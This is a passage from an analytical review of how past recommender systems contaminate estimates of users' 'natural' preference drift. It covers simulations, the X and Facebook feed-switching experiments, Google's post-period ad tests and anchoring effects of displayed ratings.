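None of these results tests a contaminated baseline. The log mixes random and even slates, and neither of the policies that generated them depended on engagement or on anything the user did earlier, although Carroll and colleagues describe part of the mixture as goal-directed. The log is therefore close to an ideal randomized experiment, with ample overlap.

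The log also contained examples of the baseline. If the policy that showed the even slate 80% of the time chose independently at each of the ten steps, about 11% of its histories, or roughly 540, consisted entirely of even slates. The model could learn natural drift directly from such histories. A platform that has spent years maximizing engagement is unlikely to have any.

Each simulated user's history also began with the preferences the user had before using any recommender. To check whether the model could reproduce natural drift across the population, Carroll and colleagues started the simulation from an empty history, and the predicted drift closely resembled the true drift. A model fitted to a real log would also start from the first recorded step, but by then other recommenders may have been shaping the user's preferences for years.

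Suppose the log had begun only after an engagement-driven policy had moved users to 270°. A baseline that started there would give an item at 270° a value of 1, so a new policy that kept showing such items would incur no penalty. If the baseline instead used users who had drifted naturally to 80°, each such pick would add 1 − (−0.98) = 1.98 to the distance.

This error might never fade. In the earlier example with a single preference, users returned to their natural level once the old content stopped, so a baseline that started in the wrong place gradually corrected itself. On the circle, 270° also attracts users, and evenly distributed slates may well leave them there. The model could then correctly predict how today's users would behave under random content, but not where they would have been without the old system. How long a starting-state error lasts depends on whether tastes return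 to one level or can settle at several.

### Reconstructing initial preferences

Carroll and colleagues try to estimate how users' preferences would have developed without the influence of past recommender systems. They use the two-stage method introduced earlier, which has four steps.

1. Train a network to infer a user's initial preferences from everything after the first pick. Nobody has recorded those preferences, so the network's estimate passes through the choice model to give a probability for each item on the first slate. Training adjusts the network until it gives high probability to the items users really picked first.
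2. Use Bayes' rule to add the evidence from the first pick itself. The probability of each possible initial preference is multiplied by the chance that someone with that preference would have made that pick, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1.
3. Train another network to reproduce each user's recorded picks from the estimated initial preferences and the history up to that point. This teaches it how people with different starting points respond to slates.
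4. Give this network the user's estimated initial preferences and simulate forward from the first step, with slates from the safe policy in place of those the user saw. Averaging over many simulated histories gives the baseline.

A single pick adds little information. Suppose a user's later behaviour leaves initial preferences of 110° and 150° equally likely, and their first pick from an even slate was at 100°. If β is 1 at both points, that pick is about 1.4 times as likely for someone who started at 110°, which raises the probability of 110° from 50% to only about 58%. The rest of the evidence has to come from later picks, which provide less information about initial preferences as users converge on the same region.

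The procedure depends on a known choice model at every stage, because only that model links picks to preferences. It also needs early records that still carry information about the user's original tastes. "Initial" means the first step in the log, so if a company has deleted its oldest records, or if users arrived after years on another video site, the first network will recover preferences that recommenders had already shaped. The safe policy also has to resemble the policies in the log. Carroll and colleagues warn that the estimates can be less accurate if the safe policy leads to histories very different from those used in training.

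The simulation met all of these conditions. On the test histories, the estimates of initial preferences were about as accurate as an exact calculation with the true dynamics, and a wrong choice model reduced their accuracy less than it reduced that of forecasts. But this was an easy test, because the whole cohort started near 130°. Guessing 130° for every user, without using the records, would be within 20° about two-thirds of the time. Real users start with much more varied tastes, so estimates for them would have to rely far more on each person's own history.

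To test the complete procedure, Carroll and colleagues computed the course each test user's preferences would have taken under the random recommender and compared it with the prediction. A real experiment could not make this comparison, because each user has only one past. The predictions were somewhat worse than the model's other estimates. They attribute this to errors in the estimated initial preferences and to the change of policy. The scores in the table suggest that projecting forward also adds considerable error. For the unpenalized policy, the estimate that needed only initial preferences was off by 1.36, and the one that also needed the natural course was off by 3.14.

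The evidence for reconstruction comes from ten-step histories, a narrow cohort and randomized slates. It supports using reconstruction on users whose records begin when they joined a platform, if the platform also showed them varied content, but it gives little reason to trust an estimate of someone's tastes in 2021 based on what they clicked on in 2026.

### Random content also moves preferences

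In the simulations behind both 2022 proposals, random content shifted users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues' even slates moved most users from around 130° towards 80°. Farquhar and colleagues found that a completely random policy also caused some drift.

Their experiment uses a simulation from earlier work by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the simulation draws users at random, with more loyal types more likely to appear, and a small neural network chooses an article type for each of them. The user clicks with a probability equal to their current interest in that type. Each click raises the loyalty of the user's type by 0.03. Being shown an article raises interest in its type by 0.003, whether or not the user clicks, and the simulation then rescales the interests. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, and every ten steps, copies of the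 most successful recommenders replaced the least successful.

Farquhar and colleagues measured how far users' interests moved from their starting values across 100 runs. By the end, ordinary training had caused more drift than every other method except one, discussed below. All three versions of the path-specific objective reduced the drift with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Interests moved even under the random policy, which learned nothing and had no incentive to change anyone. This happened because users in this simulation always become more interested in what they see. The paper reports the amounts only in a graph.

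A short calculation shows how random content could weaken a strong interest. Suppose a user's interests in the ten topics add up to 1, with 0.3 for a favourite. Each randomly chosen article adds 0.003 to one topic, and every interest is then divided by 1.003 to keep the total at 1. On average, the favourite's lead over an equal share of 0.1 shrinks by about 0.3% per article, so it halves after about 230 articles. Under these assumptions, using random content as the baseline means treating the gradual loss of a strong interest as natural. A recommender that helped a keen woodworker stay keen would then depart from the baseline.

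Farquhar and colleagues also tried the opposite assumption, that a favourite topic grows in appeal. Yet the random baseline, the growing-favourite baseline and a baseline fixed at initial interests all reduced drift by similar amounts, with the random one slightly ahead. This makes sense because each baseline removes the incentive to change tastes. A drift penalty would be more sensitive to the choice of baseline.

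Recommenders also caused drift by predicting users' interests accurately. An earlier method, context swapping, regularly moves recommenders between groups of users so that no recommender benefits for long from changes it has caused. In the test by Farquhar and colleagues, it slowed learning and drift at first, but later it made the recommenders more accurate, so users saw the same topics more often and their interests drifted further. A past recommender could therefore have changed tastes considerably just by predicting them well, and a search for signs of deliberate steering would miss this.

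The effect of random content on people depends on the assumed dynamics. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, people turn towards items they like and away from items they dislike. Content drawn evenly from all directions therefore leaves a user's tastes pointing the same way on average, because the sideways pushes cancel. With a lopsided catalogue, they don't cancel. Suppose the old system's rewards have led creators to make four commentary videos for every woodworking video. Fifteen videos drawn in that proportion would move the woodworker with tastes of (0.96, 0.28) and a response strength of 0.2 to about (0.55, 0.83), slightly past their actual 2026 tastes. The random baseline would then reproduce the old system's effect through the catalogue alone, which is a surroundings error.

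Dean and Morgenstern also give an algorithm that mixes content so as to leave a user's preferences approximately unchanged, provided the available content is varied enough. However, the algorithm requires the user's initial preferences, which a contaminated log lacks. Content that has no effect on a user therefore differs from random content, which can be chosen without that information.

### Behaviour can change while preferences stay the same

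The simulations so far assume that recommendations change tastes. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) instead kept users' preferences fixed and simulated a system that repeatedly learns from behaviour it has influenced. Any change over time in this simulation therefore comes from the system and the catalogue.

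Chaney and colleagues compared four common types of recommender with random recommendations and with ideal ones based on users' true preferences, averaging the results over ten simulated communities. Each community had 100 users, and ten new items appeared at every step. The paper gives the length of a run as 1,000 steps in one place, but both of its training schedules add up to 100. In one schedule, users saw only new items for a start-up period of 50 steps, then the recommender was trained once on the data from those steps and ran for another 50. In the other, the start-up period lasted ten steps, and the recommender retrained on all earlier data at each of the remaining 90.

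Their main measure was the overlap between two similar users' choices, calculated as the number of items both had consumed divided by the number either had consumed. For example, if two people each consumed ten items and had four in common, the overlap is 4/16, or 0.25. They then subtracted the overlap the same pair would have had under ideal recommendations, because people with similar tastes should make some of the same choices.

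After a single round of training, overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. With repeated training, it rose above the ideal level under all four common recommenders and kept rising, without a matching gain in how much users valued what they consumed. Random recommendations did not have this effect. Users who got less value than they would have under ideal recommendations tended to be those whose choices had become most similar to other people's. Chaney and colleagues report the sizes of these effects only in graphs.

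Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the simulation in *T-RECS* from the published description, without the original code, and ran 400 trials for each recommender under each schedule. Their figures did not match exactly, partly because some implementation details differed, but they also found much more convergence with repeated training. A programming error or an unlucky set of ten communities is therefore a less likely explanation for the original result. Because both teams used nearly the same assumptions, the agreement is not evidence that the simulated users are realistic.

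The result matters for a natural-drift baseline because preference dynamics models infer tastes from picks. In the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, the appeal of an item in position $n$ of a list is multiplied by $n^{-0.8}$, so an item in second place has about 57% of the appeal it would have in first. Suppose a user values woodworking at 0.6 and commentary at 0.5. If commentary comes first and woodworking second, their appeals are 0.5 and about 0.34, and the user picks commentary. If the old recommender gradually moved commentary to the top, an analyst who ignored position would infer that the user's taste for commentary was growing, even though it never changed.

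The choice model of Carroll and colleagues accounts for how common each kind of content is on a slate, but not for where each item appears, so applying it unchanged to a ranked feed could produce this mistake. The baseline would then include drift that never happened. A penalty based on it would count a return to woodworking as a change in the user, when only the order of the list had changed.

To reduce the problem when preferences are not directly observable, Kanwal and Tran propose comparing the choices that people's preferences would lead them to make in one fixed situation. A platform could occasionally show users the same list in the same order and check whether their choices differed. This would separate a change of taste from a change in the feed, but it would not show what caused the change of taste.

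### Simulations from 2025 and 2026

The experiments by Carroll, Farquhar, Chaney and their colleagues are early tests. The obvious next step is to fit a drift model to logs from a simulated engagement-driven recommender and compare the model's baseline with the known true baseline. Searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no simulation that does this, though several recent ones cover parts of the problem.

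*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies a content-generating model that retrains on the outputs users select, while users' preferences move towards what the model produces. This kind of feedback could contaminate a log, but the paper specifies the rule by which preferences change and analyses the long-run result. It does not examine whether someone could recover that rule from the records alone. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) also treats a recommender and its users' opinions as a single loop. Its review of earlier work describes a model in which recommendations made opinions more extreme and extreme opinions raised engagement, which sped up the process.

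Other researchers now use large language models as simulated users. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) gives these users a persona, a memory and the ability to reflect on past experience, and compares how different recommenders narrow what they see. Such users may behave more realistically than points on a circle, but researchers don't set their tastes as numbers, so it is harder to know how those tastes would have drifted naturally.

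*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) comes closer to what a company might do. It trains a recommender on a learned model of user engagement and compares policies over ten rounds of simulated interaction. The new recommender collected the most reward, but that reward was assigned by the learned model, which the paper cautions is "not an oracle". Nobody can check such a score against the truth, and the gap between 2.05 and −1.09 in the earlier experiment shows how far off it can be.

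Results also depend heavily on how researchers build their simulations. Lucherini and colleagues surveyed 15 simulation studies of recommenders and related systems. Most used their own software and measures, and studies of echo chambers had reached conflicting conclusions. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) likewise concludes from its review that modelling choices critically shape outcomes. A test of contaminated baselines would therefore have to cover several rules for how preferences change, including some in which tastes return to one level and some in which they can settle at any of several levels.

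The circle simulation could be adapted to separate the three kinds of contamination. One version would isolate dynamics error by having the engagement-driven policy produce the whole log, starting from users' first step. A second would isolate starting-state error by running that policy unrecorded until users' preferences had moved, then logging their responses to random slates. A third would isolate surroundings error by starting users fresh and showing them random slates from a catalogue tilted towards 270°. Each version would compare the fitted baseline with the course the same users would have taken with no earlier system and an even catalogue. These simulations would need little computing, since Carroll and colleagues trained each of their policies in under half an hour on a laptop.

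## Field experiments that switch a feed algorithm on or off

Researchers can rerun the past without the old recommender for simulated users, but for real users they can only change what happens next, by giving some people a different feed at random and comparing them with everyone else. The obvious experiment is to switch the algorithm off for people who have used it for years. If their tastes and opinions stay the same, that does not necessarily mean the algorithm had little influence on them.

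If users don't change when researchers switch off a feed algorithm, the algorithm may still have influenced them. When an algorithm's effect is temporary, people change when researchers switch it on and return to how they were when researchers switch it off. When the effect is lasting, people stay changed after the algorithm is gone. An experiment that only switches the algorithm off therefore gives the same result for a lasting effect as for no effect. To tell these apart, researchers also have to switch the algorithm on for people who have been doing without it.

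If nobody's tastes changed after the feed algorithm was switched off, the result would also seem to confirm the no-effect model from the commentary example, even if the algorithm had already shifted everyone's tastes.

### Switching in both directions on X

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested switching the algorithm on and switching it off in the same experiment. In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between a chronological "Following" feed and an algorithmic "For you" feed, which reordered posts, hid some and added others from accounts the user did not follow.

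The researchers worked without X's cooperation. The survey company YouGov recruited US users who reported using X at least several times a month, and participants received a small payment for staying on one feed between two surveys. The 4,965 people who completed both surveys took part for an average of just over seven weeks between July and September 2023. At the start, 76% of them used the default algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological feed. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds with equal probability, regardless of which one they had been using.

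The closing survey asked participants which policy issues they would prioritize, what they thought of the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, and how they saw the war in Ukraine. Gauthier and colleagues combined the answers into one index. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm scored 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those who stayed (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), roughly the difference between the 50th and the 55th percentile.

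Among people who had started on the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one had no significant effect (0.017 standard deviations in the conservative direction, p = 0.453). The p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.06, so the experiment was precise enough to detect a return of 0.12. Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other).

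Averages for individual outcomes show the same asymmetry. The figures for followed accounts come from the 2,387 participants whose public following lists the researchers could collect.

| Outcome at the end | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed on algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritized issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
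| Considered the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Random assignment supports comparing the two groups that started on the same feed, whether chronological or algorithmic. Comparing groups that started on different feeds is riskier, because users had chosen their starting feeds themselves. Still, after seven weeks, users who were switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one looked more like long-time users of the algorithmic feed than like those who stayed on the chronological feed.

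The shift in opinion seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Gauthier and colleagues caution that their sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

### Accounts that users keep following

To find out why switching the algorithm off had no effect, the researchers offered participants a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. A post in the algorithmic feed was about 20% more likely to be conservative than one in the same person's chronological feed, and 3% more likely to be liberal. It was also 27% more likely to come from a political activist and 58% less likely to come from a news organization.

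People who switched to the algorithm also began to follow more conservative activists, but the switch had no significant effect on how many liberal accounts or news outlets they followed. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts.

The extension recorded both feeds, so Gauthier and colleagues could see which posts people using the algorithmic feed would have seen if they had switched to the chronological one. Among users who started on the chronological feed, seven weeks with the algorithm raised the share of posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds by 9.0 percentage points compared with users who never switched. This is a 60% increase, from roughly 15% of posts to 24%, though its size is uncertain (95% interval 2.6 to 15.5 points). The two groups' chronological feeds did not differ in this way before the experiment, which makes a chance difference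 between the groups less likely.

A few new accounts might be enough to cause a shift of this size. A chronological feed shows each account in proportion to how often it posts, so a handful of prolific activists can fill much of it.

The 9.0 points are also more than the difference between the two feeds. On average, the share of conservative posts was only 2.9 percentage points higher in a participant's algorithmic feed than in their chronological feed. But most participants were long-time users of the algorithm, and their chronological feeds may already have contained accounts they had found through it. If so, this difference underestimates what the algorithm has added over the years.

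### What happens if the chronological feed is the baseline

If X had penalized its 2023 algorithm for moving opinions away from a chronological-feed baseline, the penalty would have depended on which feed participants started on. For the three-quarters who started on the algorithmic feed, opinions under the two feeds were almost the same, so the penalty would have been close to zero, even though these users had the longest exposure to the algorithm. For those who started on the chronological feed, opinions under the two feeds differed by 0.12 standard deviations.

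Survey answers differ from the preferences that a recommender model estimates. Users' choices about which accounts to follow are closer to those preferences, but switching the algorithm off made almost no difference to these choices either, as the table above shows.

The altered follow lists are a clear case of surroundings error. The experiment can't establish whether there is also a lasting starting-state error, because newly exposed users' opinions and follow lists changed together. Removing the newly followed accounts should let the opinions drift back if those accounts sustain them, but would change little if the opinions have settled at a new level by themselves, as preferences can in the circle simulation.

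Other evidence makes it less likely that long-exposed users' attitudes can no longer be changed. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which another team used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down within X's algorithmic feed, which changed users' affective polarization. So changing the feed can still affect people who have used the algorithm, at least on that measure, if it changes the right posts. Switching to a chronological feed may not have this effect because users still see posts from the activists they follow.

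A platform could try to remove the influence of past recommendations from the chronological feed by leaving out accounts that the user first found through a recommendation. This would overcorrect by also removing accounts the user would have found anyway. It also wouldn't undo changes in the user's taste, which affect whom they follow next.

### Users had chosen their starting feed

The asymmetry could also reflect differences between the users, because X had not assigned their original feeds at random and choosing the chronological one took a deliberate step. Users who had chosen it were about a year and a half older on average and more likely to be white and to be college-educated. They also used X more often and were more likely to use it for hard news. These differences, rather than their time without the algorithm, may explain why they reacted more strongly to it.

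Gauthier and colleagues checked this in two ways. They reweighted the participants so that each starting group had the background characteristics of the other, and the asymmetry remained. They also used those characteristics to predict how likely each person was to have started on the chronological feed. People who resembled typical chronological users reacted no differently from the rest, whichever feed they had used, although they should have if background explained the asymmetry.

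People who had to change feeds also dropped out slightly more often than those who did not (22.7% versus 20.9%). The researchers calculated how much selective dropout could have distorted the estimates and concluded that it does not explain the results.

None of this addresses traits the survey did not measure. Gauthier and colleagues accept that such traits may explain part of the asymmetry. They mention autonomy and a desire for control, which could lead someone both to choose the chronological feed and to respond differently to the same posts.

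The experiment also did not switch the algorithm on and then off again for any participant. Participants took the closing survey while still on their assigned feeds, so it did not test whether opinions that changed under the algorithm would last after it was switched off. That they would last is inferred from long-time users, whose opinions stayed the same when the algorithm was switched off. A more direct test would start with users on the chronological feed, move a random half of them to the algorithmic feed for seven weeks, move that half back, and survey both groups again some weeks later. Random assignment would make unmeasured traits the same in both groups on average.

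The users who started on the chronological feed are not a pure comparison group either, because many of them had probably used Twitter's feed algorithm before. Twitter introduced it in 2016 and made it the default. Any lasting influence it had on these users would be missing from the 0.12. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán notes that the experiment provides no information about people new to the platform, and that the effect might grow or fade over a longer period.

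### Re-reading the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram

Before the X study, the best-known evidence came from an experiment that academics ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. The change had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Op-Ed on questionable Meta study*, Meta and some prominent headlines presented this as causal evidence against the idea that feed algorithms harm democracy by polarizing people.

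The Facebook and Instagram experiment only switched the algorithm off. Philine Widmer, a co-author of the X study, makes this point in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026), adding that the users in earlier work may have been exposed to the algorithm for years. The null result on Facebook and Instagram matches what happened on X when long-time users switched the algorithm off. The result would be the same whether the algorithm had a lasting influence or none.

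Researchers also dispute what the chronological feed was compared with. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that around the time of the election Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ordinary feed algorithm to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. These changes altered the control group's feed partway through the experiment.

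Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using a different dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. They conclude that the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of the reported difference. If those changes caused the whole 24% fall, and the fall applied throughout the experiment but only to the algorithmic feed, the share under the ordinary algorithm would have been about 22% lower than in the chronological feed (0.591/0.76 ≈ 0.78).

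This correction is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the period of the changes did not exactly match that of the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues add that a surge in election misinformation may have affected their estimate.

Courthouse News reported that *Science*, which had published the experiment, responded with an editorial and a letter from the original team. Meta told the journal's editor that it had been forthcoming about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. The original team had acknowledged in its paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues consider a control condition that changes during the experiment a more serious problem than that limitation,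 because it affects what the comparison means.

The dispute is mainly about content, but it also bears on attitudes. If the emergency changes made the algorithmic feed milder than usual, there was less of a contrast between the two feeds and less chance of detecting an effect. Several explanations for the null result therefore remain open:

- The algorithm had already influenced users through the accounts, groups and opinions they had acquired, and three months without it did not undo this.
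- The algorithm had little influence on these attitudes. Facebook and Instagram differ from X in their content and in what their owners want from the algorithm.
- The effects of the chronological feed cancelled out. Guess and colleagues found that it showed people more political and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook, and that people spent much less time there.
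- The emergency changes reduced the difference between the feeds.
- The survey measures were hard to move. On X, partisanship and affective polarization did not change even when the algorithm came on, whereas views on current events did.

Switching the algorithm on for people who had not been using it would have helped separate the first two, but the Meta experiment had no such group. The X results make a lasting influence on Facebook more plausible but do not establish it. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the two studies complement each other and do not conflict. He attributes the difference to how the platforms work and make money.

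The dispute also matters for fitting preference dynamics models to records from 2020. The exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are not publicly known. A researcher who assumes the feed policy was constant in those months could mistake the effect of an emergency measure for a change in what users wanted.

### Leaving the platform altogether

In deactivation experiments, people stop using a platform entirely for a time. Gauthier and colleagues discuss two. Deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. Deactivation during the 2020 election reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, although this effect did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

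These results fit the follow-list explanation. People who switch to a chronological feed still see accounts they found through the algorithm, but people who leave the platform do not. If those accounts sustain the algorithm's influence, leaving the platform should change people more than switching off the algorithm, and it seems to have done so.

The comparison is weak, however, because the experiments took place in different years and measured different things. Leaving also removes much more than the algorithm's lasting influence. It cuts people off from friends' posts and from news they would have chosen themselves, and it frees the time they used to spend there. Any of these could explain any drop in polarization.

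For the same reason, deactivation is a doubtful source for a natural-drift baseline. It approximates life without the platform, not use of the platform without a recommender. If the woodworker with the new interest in commentary left the video site, they might watch less commentary because they watched fewer videos. They might also move to another site with its own recommender. A baseline that started on the day they left would still have a starting-state error.

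### Feeds that change for everyone

Searches up to October 2026 found no experiment that repeats the two-way switch. Researchers have instead tested alternative ways of ranking posts. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), survey companies recruited 9,386 social media users, mostly in the summer of 2024. A control group kept its usual feeds, and each of the other participants saw a feed altered by one of five alternative rankers. Four of the rankers were meant to reduce polarization and the fifth to increase knowledge of the news. Because no group went without an algorithm, the experiment can show whether a platform could do better than it does now, but not how the existing system has changed its users.

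*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026) used a similar approach on the social network Bluesky, where participants saw different feeds for eight weeks.

Each of these experiments changes the feeds of at most a few thousand people and leaves everyone else's unchanged. A participant on a chronological feed still reads posts by people who have algorithmic feeds and may write with the algorithm in mind. This is another source of surroundings error, and a larger sample does not remove it.

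Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, use a model to estimate what would happen if everyone switched. They fitted it to Italian Twitter users' retweets of politicians, parties and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. One part of the model determines whose posts a user sees in a given month, and the other determines how likely the user is to retweet them. In 54 of 55 cases, the model described the next month's retweets better than simply repeating the previous month's.

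Pisani and colleagues simulate a chronological feed by showing each user only the accounts they retweeted in the previous month, in proportion to how often those accounts post. When every user switched to this feed, retweets fell by an average of 1.5 per user per month. Users also spread their attention over more accounts, and the audiences of different accounts became less separate. Both changes appeared in every simulated run. The researchers stress that experiments on individuals could not have detected such changes in the debate as a whole.

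This simulated feed is a contaminated baseline, though, because it consists of accounts that users retweeted while the old algorithm was choosing much of what they saw. That algorithm had been running for about two years when the data begin. The model also assumes that users who retweeted nothing from an account last month will retweet nothing from it this month, so they can lose connections but never form new ones. Pisani and colleagues acknowledge that they capture only the immediate response and leave out slower changes, such as changes in whom people follow and what prominent accounts post. Their results describe the first month after a switch-off for everyone, so they don't show how the Italian debate would have developed if Twitter had never introduced an algorithm.

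### Treating two groups alike afterwards

Google's search advertising team faced a version of the persistence problem years earlier, when it wanted to know whether people who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads in general. Comparing clicks between people who see more ads and people who see fewer cannot isolate this learning, because the number of ads also affects clicks directly. The direct effect is usually much larger than the learned one, and it varies with the season and with other changes to the site.

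Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe a simple solution, the post-period test. The company treats two random groups differently for several months, then gives both the same treatment. Any difference that remains in this final period must come from what people learned earlier, because the direct effect of the different treatments has ended. The company also treats both groups identically before the experiment to check that they are comparable.

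Suppose a video site gives one random group of users an engagement-driven feed for two months and gives another group a neutral feed. Users in the first group click on an average of 90 commentary videos a month and users in the second click on 30, but much of that difference comes from what the site offered them. The site then gives both groups the neutral feed. If the first group now averages 36 and the second still averages 30, the remaining difference of 6 is the change the first group learned from its earlier feed. Repeating the measurement later would show whether that change fades.

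The post-period test gives no result until the treatment has ended. To track the change during the treatment, Hohnhold and colleagues add another experiment, which gives the new treatment to a different random set of users each day. These users get the ordinary treatment at almost all other times. Each day, the researchers can compare that day's set with people who have had the new treatment for weeks. Both groups see the same version of the site that day, so a difference in clicks reflects their different histories.

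The Google team used this method to follow ten changes to its advertising system. People became more or less willing to click depending on the quality of the ads, and each group's willingness approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve. The findings led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) say in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the method can also measure learned changes outside advertising.

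A recommender makes it harder to treat two groups alike, because even if both return to the same personalized feed, it will use their different histories to show them different videos. A chronological feed has the same problem when the groups follow different accounts. Any remaining difference between the groups then combines changes in their tastes with differences in what their feeds show. To isolate tastes, the site could show both groups the same fixed list of videos. The difference in follow lists is also worth measuring. The comparison of chronological feeds on X is close to a post-period test of that difference, because it applies one rule to both groups and attributes the difference in posts to their earlier exposure.

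Post-period tests can reduce dynamics error, since they measure how much a feed changes people and how fast. If the learned difference were 4 clicks after one month and 6 after two, an exponential curve through those points would level off at 8. An analyst could then estimate the effect of years of exposure from a much shorter experiment. This assumes the curve is exponential, as the Google team observed for ads, which may not hold for political tastes. The team also measured the change for whole groups, while the drift penalty of Carroll and colleagues requires a baseline for each user.

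The test is least informative for people who have already used an engagement-driven feed for years. They may have little left to learn from it, so two more months would produce only a small difference between the groups, and the analyst would underestimate the feed's initial effect. Moving half of them to a neutral feed for two months would measure how fast they unlearn. On X, users appear to have hardly unlearned at all. In either case, the effects of past use are equal on average in the two groups, so they cancel out of the difference.

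## Ratings shaped by earlier predictions, and attempts to correct them

Experiments with live users can only measure a feed's effects from now on. To find out what users liked in earlier years, an analyst has to use old records. The ratings in those records can be biased because some sites show users a predicted rating for an item before asking them to rate it, and the prediction influences the rating they give.

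### How a displayed prediction moves a rating

Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, asked people to re-rate films they had rated before. When people saw no prediction, they mostly repeated their earlier ratings. When the researchers displayed a supposed prediction one point above or below the earlier rating, the new ratings tended to move towards it.

These participants were recalling films they had already seen, so the number may have affected their ratings only because they didn't remember the films well. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, avoided this problem by having people rate something they had just seen for the first time. Their 2011 workshop paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, gives the details of what appear to be the same three experiments.

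In the first, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5 in half-star steps. A control group of 29 saw no prediction. The others read that a recommender system had predicted they would rate the episode either 1.5 or 4.5, but the researchers had made up both numbers. Among people who read this before watching, the average rating was 2.78 with the low number and 3.48 with the high one, compared with 3.22 in the control group. The 0.70-point gap between the low and high groups equals 0.71 standard deviations.

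Some participants read the number only after watching, just before they rated the episode. Their ratings differed by 0.55 points (2.88 and 3.43), and the timing made no significant difference. A number that appears after the episode can't have changed how much anyone enjoyed watching it, so Adomavicius and colleagues think the influence probably occurs while people are deciding on an answer.

Two further groups read that the system was in early development and that its prediction was tentative. The gap between the high and low numbers fell to 0.25 points and was no longer significant, which the researchers take as evidence that trust in the system matters. But with about 30 people in each group, the fall from 0.70 to 0.25 could easily be due to chance, since the reported averages and standard deviations imply a p-value of about 0.2.

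The second experiment, with 197 people, used a working recommender. For each participant, it chose an unseen show with a predicted rating between 2.5 and 3.5. The researchers then displayed the prediction unchanged, raised it by 1.5, lowered it by 1.5, or displayed nothing. On average, people rated shows 0.40 points above the original prediction when they saw the raised number and 0.12 below it when they saw the lowered one. The gap between these two averages equals 0.53 standard deviations. Displaying the unaltered prediction did not change the average rating.

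In the third experiment, 61 people rated 50 jokes without predictions and then 40 with them. Ten of the displayed predictions were unaltered, and the other 30 were 0.5, 1 or 1.5 points too high or too low. On average, ratings moved by 0.35 points for every point of alteration, but the effect varied widely from person to person. For each person, the researchers calculated the correlation between the alteration and how far the rating departed from the original prediction. These correlations averaged 0.37 and ranged from −0.27 to 0.87. Chance explains part of that range, since each correlation is based on only 40 ratings.

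None of the three experiments asked people to rate the same item again days or weeks later. In the film experiment, too, people gave the altered ratings while they could see the prediction. These results therefore show that a displayed prediction changes what people report, but not that it changes what they like afterwards.

### How old predictions become data

Adomavicius and colleagues (2022) call this effect preference pollution in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*. Recommender designers usually assume that a rating depends only on the user's experience of the item. They use ratings to measure the accuracy of past predictions and to train the next model, so any influence of those predictions on the ratings affects both the accuracy measurements and the new model.

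Suppose the woodworker's opinion of commentary videos stays at 3 stars for five years, while the site, which promotes commentary, raises its displayed prediction from 3 to 4.5. If each extra point in the prediction adds 0.35 to the rating, the recorded ratings rise from 3 to about 3.5. A preference dynamics model fitted to these ratings would show the woodworker's taste for commentary growing by half a star, although it had not changed. The natural-drift baseline would start half a star too high and might keep rising.

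The old system would also look more accurate than it was, because its last prediction was 1.5 stars above the user's real opinion but only about 1 star above the recorded rating. Accuracy on recorded ratings is therefore a poor test of whether earlier predictions influenced those ratings.

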